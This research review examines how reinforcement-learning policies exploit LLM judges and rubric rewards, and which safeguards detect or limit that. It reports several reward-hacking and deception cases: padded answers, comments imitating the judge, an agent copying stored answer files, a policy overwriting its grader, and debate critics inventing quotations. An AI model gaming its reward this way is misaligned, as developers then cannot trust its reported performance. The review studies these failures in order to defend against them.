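In an example from *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), a user asks for a Spanish translation of a greeting. One answer is correct and the other mixes fragments of several languages. A judge that scored each answer as a whole gave both 100 out of 100. With a two-item checklist, the same judge gave the correct answer 95 and the other 0.

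Narrow questions can still be hard for judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which 18 judges assessed disputed criteria for instruction-following tasks. On the harder half, their balanced accuracy ranged from 56% to 85%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### What policies have gained from rubrics

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained two 7-billion-parameter policies, one on about 20,000 medical prompts and the other on about as many science prompts. A language model wrote a rubric for each prompt, using a reference answer. In the most successful version, GPT-4o-mini read the whole rubric and gave each output a single score from 1 to 10. Policies trained this way scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, than policies trained on the same kind of score without a rubric. A fixed list of four general criteria,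 such as being concise and correct, worked less well than a rubric for each prompt.

The HealthBench gain is weak evidence about exploitation, because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the test. A policy that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini in training could have scored well on the test the same way. The smaller science gain is more convincing, since that test has an answer key.

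The checklist experiments used DPO. A 72-billion-parameter judge scored each item, and a program checked items such as required keywords. The policy improved on all five benchmarks. On InFoBench, a test of detailed instructions, the share of requirements it met rose from 78.1% to 84.1%, while training on the same judge's overall scores lowered it to 76.1%. On AlpacaEval, a more general test, a conventional reward model produced a larger gain than the checklists.

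DPO gave the policy fewer chances to find new exploits than reinforcement learning would have, but in early experiments the policy still sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The researchers responded by adding a criterion to every checklist that required a direct answer without irrelevant material. Because the criteria were in plain language, they could write this correction as a single sentence.

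Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue in *Chasing the Tail* (2025; published at ICLR 2026) that a rubric most needs to distinguish very good answers from each other. Under the exponential formula given earlier for preference training, small differences in reward become large differences in probability.

Suppose the starting policy's rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the strength of the KL penalty, β, is 0.1. The trained policy then draws about 63% of its outputs from the top tenth of that range and less than 1% from the bottom half. What it learns therefore depends largely on errors in ranking the best outputs and hardly at all on errors in ranking bad ones.

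An ordinary rubric often fails there because two good answers can meet all the same criteria and tie. To break such ties, GPT-4.1 compared the two highest-scoring answers from a set written by strong models and added criteria that separated them. It then repeated this with the new rubric. In one medical case, the added criterion required recommending urgent imaging to confirm a diagnosis, which only one of the two answers did.

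The policies in the table all started from the same 8-billion-parameter model. Their win rates are against Qwen3-8B, a finished version of that model, with GPT-4.1 choosing the better answer.

| Training | Medical win rate | HealthBench score | Finance win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating a strong model's answers | 25.8% | 0.300 | 26.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, initial rubrics | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% |
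| Reinforcement learning, refined rubrics | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% |

Zhang and colleagues found that, on medical prompts, reinforcement learning with the initial rubrics was no better than imitation. In longer runs, policies trained with those rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained with the refined rubrics kept their gains for much longer but still showed overoptimization late in training, so refining the rubrics delayed exploitation without preventing it.

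The refined rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on only 47.9% of pairs of strong answers, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as errors. GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics, so the win rates can't show where its preferences were wrong.

### A weak and a strong rubric judge

Two experiments described earlier had already shown that a rubric alone does not prevent exploitation. Liu and colleagues' policies exploited a judge that had a rubric for each prompt, and the policies in CHERRL exploited biases planted alongside a rubric score. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues published a study that measured how this happens criterion by criterion. They work at Scale AI, as do Gunjal and several of the researchers behind *Chasing the Tail*, so much of the evidence for and against rubrics comes from the same company.

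They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy in four runs, two on 12,519 medical prompts and two on 19,806 science prompts, each prompt with its own rubric. The two runs in each field differed only in the judge, which was either GPT-4o-mini (weak) or the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b (strong). A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded the policies' answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used as reward.

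As the reward rises, the judge credits the policy with criteria that it did not meet before. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits that the panel rejects:

exploitation rate = (weights of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject) / (weights of all newly credited criteria).

A criterion is newly credited if the training judge accepts it now but did not 25 steps earlier. Suppose an answer newly earns credit for three criteria, with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with weight 5. The exploitation rate is then 5/10 = 50%. If one panel model accepts that criterion, the rate is zero.

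| Field and training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, strong | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, weak | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate can rise without the judge making more mistakes. If a policy earns 61 correct and 39 wrong credits in one period, then 21 correct and 39 wrong in a later one, the rate rises from 39% to 65% although the number of wrong credits is the same. In these runs, however, other measures also pointed to exploitation. Under the weak judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's reward levelled off. The medical policy's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Under the strong judge, it reached 0.316.

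Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with the weak judge for policies of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. The panel gave these larger policies higher rewards, but their exploitation rates, like the smaller policy's, began near 39% and climbed by about 25 points. If exploitation depended on the capability gap between judge and policy, the larger policies should have exploited the same judge more. The similar rates are only modest evidence against that explanation, because there was only one run per size.

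The panel can also be wrong. The researchers compared the models with medical and science experts on about 6,400 verdicts, using macro-F1, which weights performance on met and unmet criteria equally. The panel models scored 79–81, the strong training judge 80 and the weak one 75–76. The panel was therefore no closer to the experts than the strong judge. Requiring all three models to reject a criterion makes the estimated exploitation rate conservative, but it does not catch errors that all three share.

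### Three ways to earn credit for an unmet criterion

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 compared the training judge's explanation with the panel's and described why the judge had gone wrong. A smaller model then sorted the descriptions into three types. The examples below are invented and continue the question about a three-day headache.

- **Part of a compound criterion (36.0%).** The criterion requires the reply to name both a stiff neck and sudden severe pain as reasons for urgent care. The reply names only a stiff neck, and the judge accepts it.
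- **Unstated content (34.6%).** The criterion requires an explanation that taking painkillers too often can cause headaches. The reply says only to avoid taking them every day, and the judge supplies the reason itself.
- **The wrong level of precision (29.4%).** The criterion requires advice to see a doctor if the headache lasts another two days. The reply advises seeing a doctor "if it persists", which is on the right topic but gives no time.

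The weak judge gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the three types of wrong credit appeared in nearly the same proportions with both judges, and those proportions changed little during training. So the policies seem to have produced more answers that exploited the same weaknesses rather than new ones.

Splitting compound criteria into single-part ones would remove the first type, since a criterion with one part cannot be half met. The first type occurred even though the judge's prompt told it to accept a criterion only if every part was met, apart from lists of examples. Splitting would do less for the other two types, which can occur with a single claim.

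### When the judge is right and the rubric is wrong

In all of these cases, the judge misapplied a criterion. In a *rubric error*, the judge applies every criterion correctly, but the criteria together give a worse answer a higher reward, so a better judge can't fix the problem.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for rubric error by comparing the answers of the medical policy trained with the strong judge to those of the untrained model on 500 prompts. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it didn't. The models also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

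| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The way the rubrics were weighted may explain this. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a warning or a type of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that require the answer to be correct or to leave something out carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness and omission criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

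Answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. When the policy met more of the inclusion criteria on a given prompt, its answer usually contained more factual claims (correlation 0.44) and somewhat more incorrect ones (0.20). The share of incorrect claims hardly changed (−0.01), so the extra errors apparently came from the larger number of claims. If one claim in ten is wrong, an answer with 10 claims contains one error on average, and an answer with 28 contains nearly three. A rubric that checks for particular facts rewards the correct additions but usually has no criterion for the false ones.

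These are correlations, and no people took part in the comparison that favored the untrained model. That preference also depends partly on the prompt for judging without a rubric, which told the models to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard gives a longer answer a lower mark even if the same share of its claims is correct. It may be the right standard for medical advice, where one false statement can do harm, but a reader who wants thorough coverage might prefer a different one.

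The result was also weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating without a rubric fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. The smaller drop may be because the answers to these prompts grew less, from about 2,100 to 3,400 characters. The researchers link it to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to correctness and things to avoid. But those rubrics can't explain the drop in this rating, because the policy had not trained on them and judges rating without a rubric don't see them. In science, the strong-judge policy still lost to the untrained model more often than it won, but its overall rating fell by only 0.31 points.

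HealthBench scores rose in the medical run even though judges without a rubric came to prefer the untrained model. Both results can be true because HealthBench itself scores answers against a rubric. The HealthBench gains that Gunjal and *Chasing the Tail* report may therefore include some of the same effect, and neither paper's results rule it out.

Leaving criteria out sometimes does less harm. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which incomplete rubrics reduced a policy's performance only gradually, while reversing the rubrics lowered its score from 23.4 to 2.9. The omissions that Mahmoud and colleagues describe are more dangerous because they are one-sided. The rubrics rarely mention padding or false claims, and the easiest way to meet more of the listed criteria is to write more.

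### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Checking every criterion with three leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a signal that needs only the policy and the rubrics. They call it the *self-internalization gap* and compute it at each checkpoint in three steps.

1. The policy receives each of 300 prompts together with its rubric and writes ten answers.
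2. For each answer, the software calculates the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to it with the rubric in the prompt, and again without the rubric.
3. It subtracts the first average from the second and takes the mean over all the answers:

Δ = mean of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with the rubric).

For example, if the averages are −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, Δ is −0.3. A Δ closer to zero means that the policy, when given only the question, has become more likely to write the answers it would write if it were also given the rubric.

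Those answers are a useful target because the policy is good at following a rubric it can see. When the medical rubrics were in its prompt, even the untrained model scored 0.75 with the panel. Without them, no checkpoint trained with the weak judge scored above about 0.38.

Within each of the four runs, Δ correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. Two measures that both rise for most of a run will often correlate strongly, so the timing of their peaks is a better test. Under the weak judges, Δ peaked mid-training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward, and then levelled off or fell. The training judge's reward peaked at or near the end, so it never indicated when to stop. The same approach worked for the two larger policies. Longer answers alone don't seem to explain Δ, because answers grew most under the weak judges, where Δ stopped improving.

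The signal can help a developer notice when training with a weak judge no longer makes the policy better at satisfying the rubric. It can't detect errors in the rubric itself, because its target is an answer written to satisfy that rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, Δ kept moving towards zero until the end, even though judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model.

### Can better rubrics close the gap?

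One possible fix is to write the rubrics from reference answers. In a separate comparison, Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. The policy scored 35.9% when the language model that wrote the rubrics could see reference answers and 32.0% when it could not. With rubrics written by people, the score was 34.8%. The score also varied with the model that wrote the rubrics. Without reference answers, it was 34.2% with GPT-4o and 32.4% with o3-mini.

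A reference answer shows what a good reply contains, so it helps a model write criteria about facts to include. It helps less with anticipating what a policy might wrongly add. Mahmoud and colleagues used rubrics from a collection generated from reference responses, and nine-tenths of the rubrics' weight went to criteria about what to include.

Negative criteria address this more directly, but the one available test found no benefit. Gunjal and colleagues' policy scored 37.2% on HealthBench both with and without criteria that described pitfalls. The researchers suggest that language models are bad at predicting which mistakes a policy will make. The wording of the criteria may also explain the result. The instructions for medical rubrics required each pitfall to begin with either "Does not mention" or "Recommends". A penalty for failing to mention something is another reward for including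 it, so the test is weak evidence about criteria that penalize padding or false claims.

Giving more weight to the existing negative criteria might not be enough either. In the medical run with the strong judge, the policy gained 14.9 points on inclusion criteria and lost 2.0 on the others. If each group had carried half the weight, the same answers would still have raised the reward by about 6.5 points. A policy trained with those weights might have behaved differently, but the criteria would still need to cover the false claims and the padding. A general criterion such as "contains no incorrect statements" would cover the false claims, but it would require the broad, difficult judgment that rubrics are supposed to avoid.

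Rules can replace the judge for some criteria, as programs did in the checklist experiments. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study that used verifiable rewards for questions with fixed answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. The combination worked better than either reward alone. Combining them makes less of the training depend on a judge, but the judge remains as exploitable as before on open-ended answers.

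Developers can also revise the rubrics during training. Mahmoud and colleagues name this as a next step but did not test it. They cite work by Rezaei and colleagues that derives new criteria by comparing outputs. *Chasing the Tail* revised its rubrics only before training, and the changes to its medical rubrics suggest a difficulty, since only 6.6% introduced penalties or prohibitions. The most common type, at 16.7%, required answers to state something explicitly. Comparing answers from a weaker model produced more of the penalties than comparing strong answers did.

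A model that revises rubrics by comparing good answers may therefore add even more things for an answer to include. Comparing the policy's current outputs with its earlier, shorter ones might expose the padding, as long as the model comparing them isn't itself biased toward longer answers. Testing this method would require model or human judges who don't see the rubric.

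## What detects or limits exploitation during training?

The most direct way to detect exploitation during training is to sample outputs the judge accepted and regrade them with a more trusted method, such as an answer checker or a careful human reader.

### Auditing accepted outputs

Suppose an auditor checks 200 randomly chosen accepted rollouts and finds 20 wrong. The estimated error rate among accepted rollouts is then 10%, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 15%. If the audit finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. In a small run of 76,800 rollouts where the judge accepts half, 1.5% comes to 576 undeserved rewards. In the main runs of Lyu and colleagues, some tricks began to spread rapidly after fewer than half that many.

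To estimate the judge's false-positive rate, which is the share of bad outputs that it accepts, an auditor must check a sample of rejected rollouts as well as accepted ones. Accepted rollouts alone give only the error share, which is the share of accepted rollouts that are bad. Suppose the judge accepted 600 of 1,000 rollouts, 60 of them wrongly, for an error share of 10%. If 300 of the 400 rejected rollouts were also bad, the judge accepted 60 of 360 bad outputs, a false-positive rate of 17%. If only 40 of the rejected rollouts were bad, it accepted 60 of 100, or 60%.

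The error share and the false-positive rate can move in opposite directions. Suppose 500 of 1,000 rollouts are bad at the start, and the judge accepts 100 of the bad ones and 450 of the good ones. Later only 100 of 1,000 are bad, and the judge accepts 60 of those and 810 good ones. The error share, meaning the share of accepted rollouts that are bad, has dropped from 18% to 7%, while the false-positive rate, meaning the share of bad rollouts that are accepted, has tripled from 20% to 60%.

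A developer who knows both error rates can try to correct the reward. With f and m as the false-positive and false-negative rates, the corrected reward is

(r − f) / (1 − f − m).

If a judge wrongly accepts 20% of bad outputs and wrongly rejects 20% of good ones, the correction gives an accepted output a reward of 1.33 and a rejected one −0.33. Good outputs then earn 1 on average, and bad ones 0. GRPO normalizes rewards, which would cancel this correction, so developers have to apply it after computing the advantages. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points from such methods over a rule-based reward, and up to 6.7 points with reward models. The methods assume that errors don't depend on what the output contains, and nobody has tested them against an error that the policy can learn to trigger.

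### Repeating the audit

An audit covers only the outputs from one point in training, so an early audit can miss a later decline in reward accuracy. In one run that Gupta and Joshi review, the reward came from the policy's own majority answer instead of a judge. The share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within roughly 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

They recommend measuring both kinds of error on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. This makes results comparable between studies, but a developer who wants to rescue a run needs more frequent checks. In CHERRL, the test environment with planted biases, one phrase spread from 20% to 60% of outputs in fewer than 30 steps. Checking 200 rollouts every 25 steps of a 300-step run would take a person 40 hours at one minute per rollout.

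Each audit also needs new rollouts, because a developer learns little by retesting a judge on the sample used to tune it. In a code review example from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a judge tuned against 15 directories of code gave the same ratings as people 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, the same prompt matched the reference ratings only 51.9% of the time. If the full set includes the original 15, the judge matched the reference ratings for about 41% of the other 39.

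The judge may not account for the whole drop. Engineers had rated only 15 of the 54 repositories, and a model tuned to their ratings supplied the remaining labels. With only 15 items, the 95% interval around 80% is also wide, from about 55% to 93%. This was agent evaluation, in which a program repeatedly rewrites prompts, not reinforcement learning. Still, a developer who patches a judge after each audit could make the same mistake.

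Testing a model on new prompts does little to detect exploitation if the same judge scores the answers. In machine learning, a model that has learned a shortcut often does well on its training data and badly on other data. But Kenton and colleagues found that the gap between training and held-out reward was much smaller with an LLM judge than with verifiable rewards. They suggest that a trick for convincing a judge works on almost any question, whereas a mathematical skill works on only some. A high reward on held-out prompts can therefore come from exploitation that has generalised.

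### Searching the training logs

Automated detectors could alert an auditor when a training run needs inspection. Wang and colleagues built one, a language model agent with tools for reading rollouts and running its own calculations. The agent can access each rollout's training step, prompt, output and reward, along with the rubric, but not the separate rubric score or the identity of the bias the researchers planted.

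The agent compares early outputs with late ones, guesses which feature has changed, and measures how common that feature is at steps in between. It then narrows the range until it can name a step at which exploitation began. The researchers tested it on the six CHERRL runs with exploitation. The table gives the results with one of two underlying models, averaged where there was more than one trial.

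| Task and planted bias | Reference start, with range | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Health, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Health, wording | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Instructions, wording | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| Health, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 |

The agent flagged all six runs. Its estimates of when exploitation began were off by a total of 120 steps, including 82 in the format run, where the start was hard to define. Four estimates fell inside the reference range, and the other two were five or six steps early. A simpler monitor that read three outputs at each of 16 fixed steps missed three runs, although it could also read the policy's reasoning.

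The agent was less reliable at diagnosing the problem than at identifying when it began. In the health run with the wording bias, it described the problem as growing length, even though it cited the planted phrase "feel free" as evidence.

Wang and colleagues report no test of the agent on runs without exploitation, so its false-alarm rate is unknown. They had suitable runs, including two in which the policy never exploited the planted bias. The rate matters a lot if exploitation is uncommon. For example, if exploitation occurs in 10 of 100 runs, a detector that catches all 10 but also flags a fifth of the other 90 raises 28 alarms, 18 of them false.

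The test was also retrospective, so the agent could read the end of each log, where the habit was obvious, and work backwards. At step 75 of a live run, it would have only a few odd outputs as evidence. Each planted bias also left visible traces in the wording or layout. Gupta and Joshi describe another detector, for exploits by coding agents, whose F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when it could compare ten records at once. It scored between 0 and 0.4 on exploits that depended on meaning.

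Other warning signs are easy to record but hard to interpret. When Kenton and colleagues trained a policy with plain RLAIF, the judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as the policy began to exploit the judge. With a weaker judge, though, the verdicts became shorter in every version of the experiment, including one in which the judge resisted exploitation fairly well.

A test case that no honest answer can pass gives a clearer signal. One of Wahi's 47 contract cases mistakenly required an agent to report a full stop as a serious violation. The agents that passed all 47 cases had read stored answer files. Without access to the files, the score was 68.1%. Someone training a policy could similarly add a few questions that lack essential information, exclude their rewards from the update, and track whether the judge accepts more of the answers over time. This use in reinforcement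 learning is an untested suggestion.

### KL penalties and early stopping

With a KL penalty, the training objective becomes

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting policy,

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If training reached the optimum, the exponential formula given earlier would apply, and an output that scores Δ higher than another would become e^(Δ/β) times as likely relative to it.

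Suppose a trick appears in 0.1% of the starting policy's outputs and earns 0.5 more reward than ordinary answers. With the penalty weight β at 0.2, the trick would end up in about 1.2% of outputs. With β at 0.1 it would reach 13%, and with β at 0.05 it would reach 96%. The penalty would hold back a better way of answering just as much if it were equally rare and had the same reward advantage, because the penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

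This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that, with reward models, the penalty affected the gold score in much the same way as stopping earlier. It also fits the failure of KL penalties in Liu and colleagues' runs. According to an analysis that Gupta and Joshi review, a penalty can even make random errors more harmful, because the errors then lower the level at which learning settles instead of only delaying it.

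Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint from before quality fell. It saves computing but requires knowing when the decline began. If about three-quarters of answers are correct, a two-point drop between two checkpoints exceeds the margin of error only with about 3,600 gold labels per checkpoint. A ten-point drop needs about 145 per checkpoint. Human auditors can therefore catch a collapse but not the start of a slow decline. For rubric rewards, the self-internalization gap described earlier may offer a signal that needs no gold labels.

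### Several judges instead of one

An ensemble combines several scorers so that an exploit has to work on more than one of them. Researchers first tried this with reward models. *Helping or Herding?*, which Eisenstein and colleagues posted in December 2023, concludes that reward model ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it (cited in Wang and colleagues).

Scoring an output by the ensemble's minimum score instead of its average blocks more exploits but also rejects more good answers. If three judges give an output 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, the average is 0.63 but the minimum is 0.2, so one low score can veto the output. If each judge wrongly rejects 10% of good outputs, and these errors are independent, requiring all three to approve rejects 27% of good outputs.

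The correlated errors described earlier limit what the extra judges add. Chenyu Zhou's panel of three accepted 55% of the trained policy's wrong answers, only slightly fewer than its Llama judge accepted alone. A developer could have got nearly all the panel's benefit by switching to the Llama judge. However, the policy was never trained against the panel. If all three judges had supplied the reward, it might have learned to exploit the Llama judge too.

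Newer methods for combining verdicts try to account for errors that judges share. Gupta and Joshi report that one such method beat majority voting on most benchmarks and stopped two of the near-empty answers that fool many judges. But in Kohli's study, such methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual panel and a panel of independent judges. Neither study used the combined verdict as a reward in reinforcement learning.

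### Retraining the judge

Developers can also collect rollouts that the judge overrated, label them correctly and fine-tune the judge on them. Unlike a KL penalty, this addresses the specific exploit, but someone has to find it first.

The best evidence comes from a study in Gupta and Joshi's review, in which five of ten maths runs collapsed when trained against a yes-or-no judge. The researchers searched for tokens that the judge wrongly accepted and fine-tuned it to reject them. In ten repeat runs with the fine-tuned judge, the average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, because the collapsed runs had raised the original average. Across two datasets, eight runs had collapsed with the original judge, and none of them collapsed with the new one.

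Another search found new tokens that the retrained judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time, so a developer would probably need several rounds of searching and retraining. The tests covered only one pairing of policy and judge.

Another approach changes the policy's update instead of the judge. In an experiment where a policy could overwrite the program that graded its code, Gupta and Joshi identified a pattern in the policy's internal activations that accompanied cheating, then reduced the advantage of rollouts in which the pattern was strong. They report that the share of rollouts with the exploit fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of programming problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. Suppressing the pattern only when the policy wrote its answers left the exploit in 72.3% of rollouts. The method requires access to the policy's activations, and they tried it on only one exploit.

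### Mixing in verifiable rewards

If some prompts have answer keys, a developer can use a rule to score answers for part of the training. Egashira and colleagues tested how often a correct checker has to replace a faulty one. Gupta and Joshi report that using the correct checker on every tenth step was enough to make learning slower rather than stall at a plateau. Preventing a collapse required a correct checker on every second step, and the policy still kept producing the trigger word.

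One likely reason for the difference is that GRPO scores each rollout relative to the others in its group. A correct checker can penalise the trigger only if some rollouts in the group are right. If every rollout uses the trigger and is wrong, all of them earn 0 and the group contributes nothing to the update. The correct checker therefore has to be applied while the policy can still solve some of the problems.

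Which prompts get trusted labels also matters. In another study in the review, the reward normally came from the policy's own majority vote, but researchers obtained correct labels for 20% of the problems. This prevented a collapse when they chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

Developers often combine rules and judges by asking a judge only about answers that a rule has rejected. This recovers correct answers in an unusual format. One such system added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer, while another added 2.3 points but lengthened training by 25.7%. Because the judge can overturn a rejection, both systems can introduce exploitable errors into a reward that had few. The first system's developers didn't report how often its judge accepted wrong answers.

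Wahi instead uses a program to reject any proposed change that breaks a fixed limit or lowers the test score, even if an LLM approves it. In about fifty rounds of prompt optimization, such checks blocked or reversed 13 changes. Similarly, a reward could be set to zero for any output that fails a check on format, length or sources, regardless of the LLM's judgment. This protects only the qualities that a program can check.

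### Training a critic to dispute each answer

Most of these safeguards need gold labels or a second scorer, but debate uses the policy's own ability to criticize solutions. One copy of the model writes a solution, another argues that it is wrong, and a judge decides after reading both. If the critic improves along with the policy, the judge gets better help as the policy's mistakes become harder to spot.

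Some earlier work suggested that debate could discourage exploitation of the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) used DPO to train models to debate questions about a text. Judges were more accurate with debates than with arguments from one side, and the researchers thought an opponent made it harder to exploit the judge's weaknesses. But the study measured judges' accuracy and didn't test whether debate produced a better policy.

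In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most direct test so far. They trained a policy similar in size and ability to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-level maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

For each problem, training went as follows.

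1. The policy writes a solution. The judge and critic can't see its private reasoning.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, writes a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words.
3. The judge reads the question, solution and critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The solution's reward is the share of votes in its favour, r, and the critique's reward is 1 − r. The software subtracts a penalty if the critique is too long.

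About half of each batch trained the model to solve problems, and the rest trained it to criticise solutions. The rewards did not use reference answers, which served only as gold labels.

To track exploitation, the researchers compared the judge's verdicts with the gold labels using the Matthews correlation coefficient. Where TP and TN count correctly accepted and correctly rejected solutions, and FP and FN count the false positives and false negatives, it is

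(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

A coefficient of 1 means every verdict is correct, and 0 means the verdicts carry no information. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. If the judge accepts 63 of the correct solutions and 9 of the 30 wrong ones, the coefficient is 0.61. If it later accepts 69 correct and 27 wrong solutions, the coefficient drops to 0.20, although the judge's accuracy falls only from 84% to 72%.

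With plain RLAIF, the coefficient declined steadily. The policy began inserting comments that imitated the judge or the critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The reward rose while accuracy fell. With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed close to its peak. The table shows the peaks on held-out problems.

| Reward | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval | Runs |
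|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | 71.7% | 3 |
| Judge with a trained critic | 74.7% | 73.7% | 4 |
| Verifiable reward | 77.3% | 75.9% | 1 |

The critic raised the peak by about two points and closed 45% of the gap to verifiable rewards. The researchers acknowledge that the intervals are too narrow because the calculation treats several answers to one question as independent. The 45% also depends on a single run with verifiable rewards. If that run had peaked one point higher or lower, the figure would have been about 37% or 57%.

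Keeping accuracy near its peak may matter more than the two points. Kenton and colleagues used gold labels to find each peak, but developers who need an LLM judge usually don't have them. Choosing the wrong checkpoint does less harm if accuracy holds steady.

Debate also helped a weaker judge, which was not allowed to reason and had to give its verdict in fewer than 50 words. The critic alone protected this judge less than the ordinary one, but adding a third turn, in which the policy answered the critique, raised accuracy almost to the level of the ordinary judge with a critic. The third turn did not help the ordinary judge.

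Several simpler changes did not help. When the judge chose between two solutions, the policy exploited it faster than before. Making the policy number its steps lowered the peak and made the later decline worse. In early tests, critics that didn't train alongside the policy did no better than plain RLAIF.

### When the critic exploits the judge

The judge also rewards the critic, so the critic can learn to exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, critiques became much longer and won on almost every prompt because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to this unless developers restrict the players. A 150-word limit prevented the problem, but a short critique can't always explain a subtle mistake.

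Even with a limit, the critics weren't honest. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the reward favored winning, and late in training it rarely conceded. Against the weakened judge, it invented quotations and claimed that the policy had misread the question. The researchers also used gold labels to train another critic to convince the judge of the truth. It improved slowly, although a critic trained only to classify solutions did well, so the difficulty seems to lie in persuading this judge rather than in finding the errors.

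A concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026), which trained solvers and critics on maths problems with a similar set-up, had a less encouraging result. The solvers became more accurate, but the critics won with spurious objections, and exploitation got worse during training. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen3 model trained in that study could already solve most of the study's easier problems. They suspect this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. The critics in Kenton and colleagues' study had more room to improve by finding real errors.

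That may explain the difference, but the models, the problems and the training method all differed between the two experiments. In both, solvers could improve while critics misled the judge. If false objections lower the rewards of right and wrong solutions by about the same amount, the right ones still score higher within a group. A critic that is especially good at attacking correct solutions would be more harmful.

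Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest a test that developers could run before training. Debate without any training helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. They didn't test whether these conditions also predict success in training.

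All the training results here come from mathematics, where a critic can point to a wrong step. Nobody has yet shown that a critic helps in the same way with essays or medical advice, where a persuasive objection is harder to check.

### Keeping the reasoning out of the reward

Many policies write private reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI states in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during training. Kenton and colleagues also hid it from their judge.

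If a judge scored the reasoning, training would favour reasoning that the judge scores highly. A policy might then stop mentioning an exploit but keep using it. Reasoning that was never directly rewarded is therefore more useful to an auditor. In Wahi's contract tests, one agent found the stored answer, and its recorded reasoning continued, "We will output this exact string." An auditor searching for such statements would have caught it at once.

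Hiding the model's reasoning from the judge doesn't guarantee that the reasoning will reveal exploitation. The fixed monitor in the CHERRL test had access to it and still missed half the runs. Training on the final answers can also change the reasoning indirectly, since the same weights produce both.

### How much speed the safeguards use up

The medical run described earlier, with about 350 steps of 115 seconds, allows a rough comparison. Having 40 people label 92,000 comparisons instead would have taken a working week, or about 104 hours from Monday morning to Friday afternoon. LLM judging adds six hours to the run, so it saves about 98 hours. The table estimates how much of that saving each safeguard would use up, assuming that four people are always available, each label takes one minute, and training waits for the labels.

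| Safeguard | Assumption | Extra hours | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | The starting policy reads every rollout, 5 seconds per step | 0.5 | Under 1% |
| Log-reading agent | Runs alongside training | 0 | None |
| Ten audits | 200 rollouts each | 8 | 9% |
| Three judges | Two more judging rounds of 60 seconds per step | 12 | 12% |
| Five judge updates | 1,000 new labels each, not counting retraining | 21 | 21% |
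| Trained critic | Up to eight times as many steps | Up to 78 | Up to 80% |

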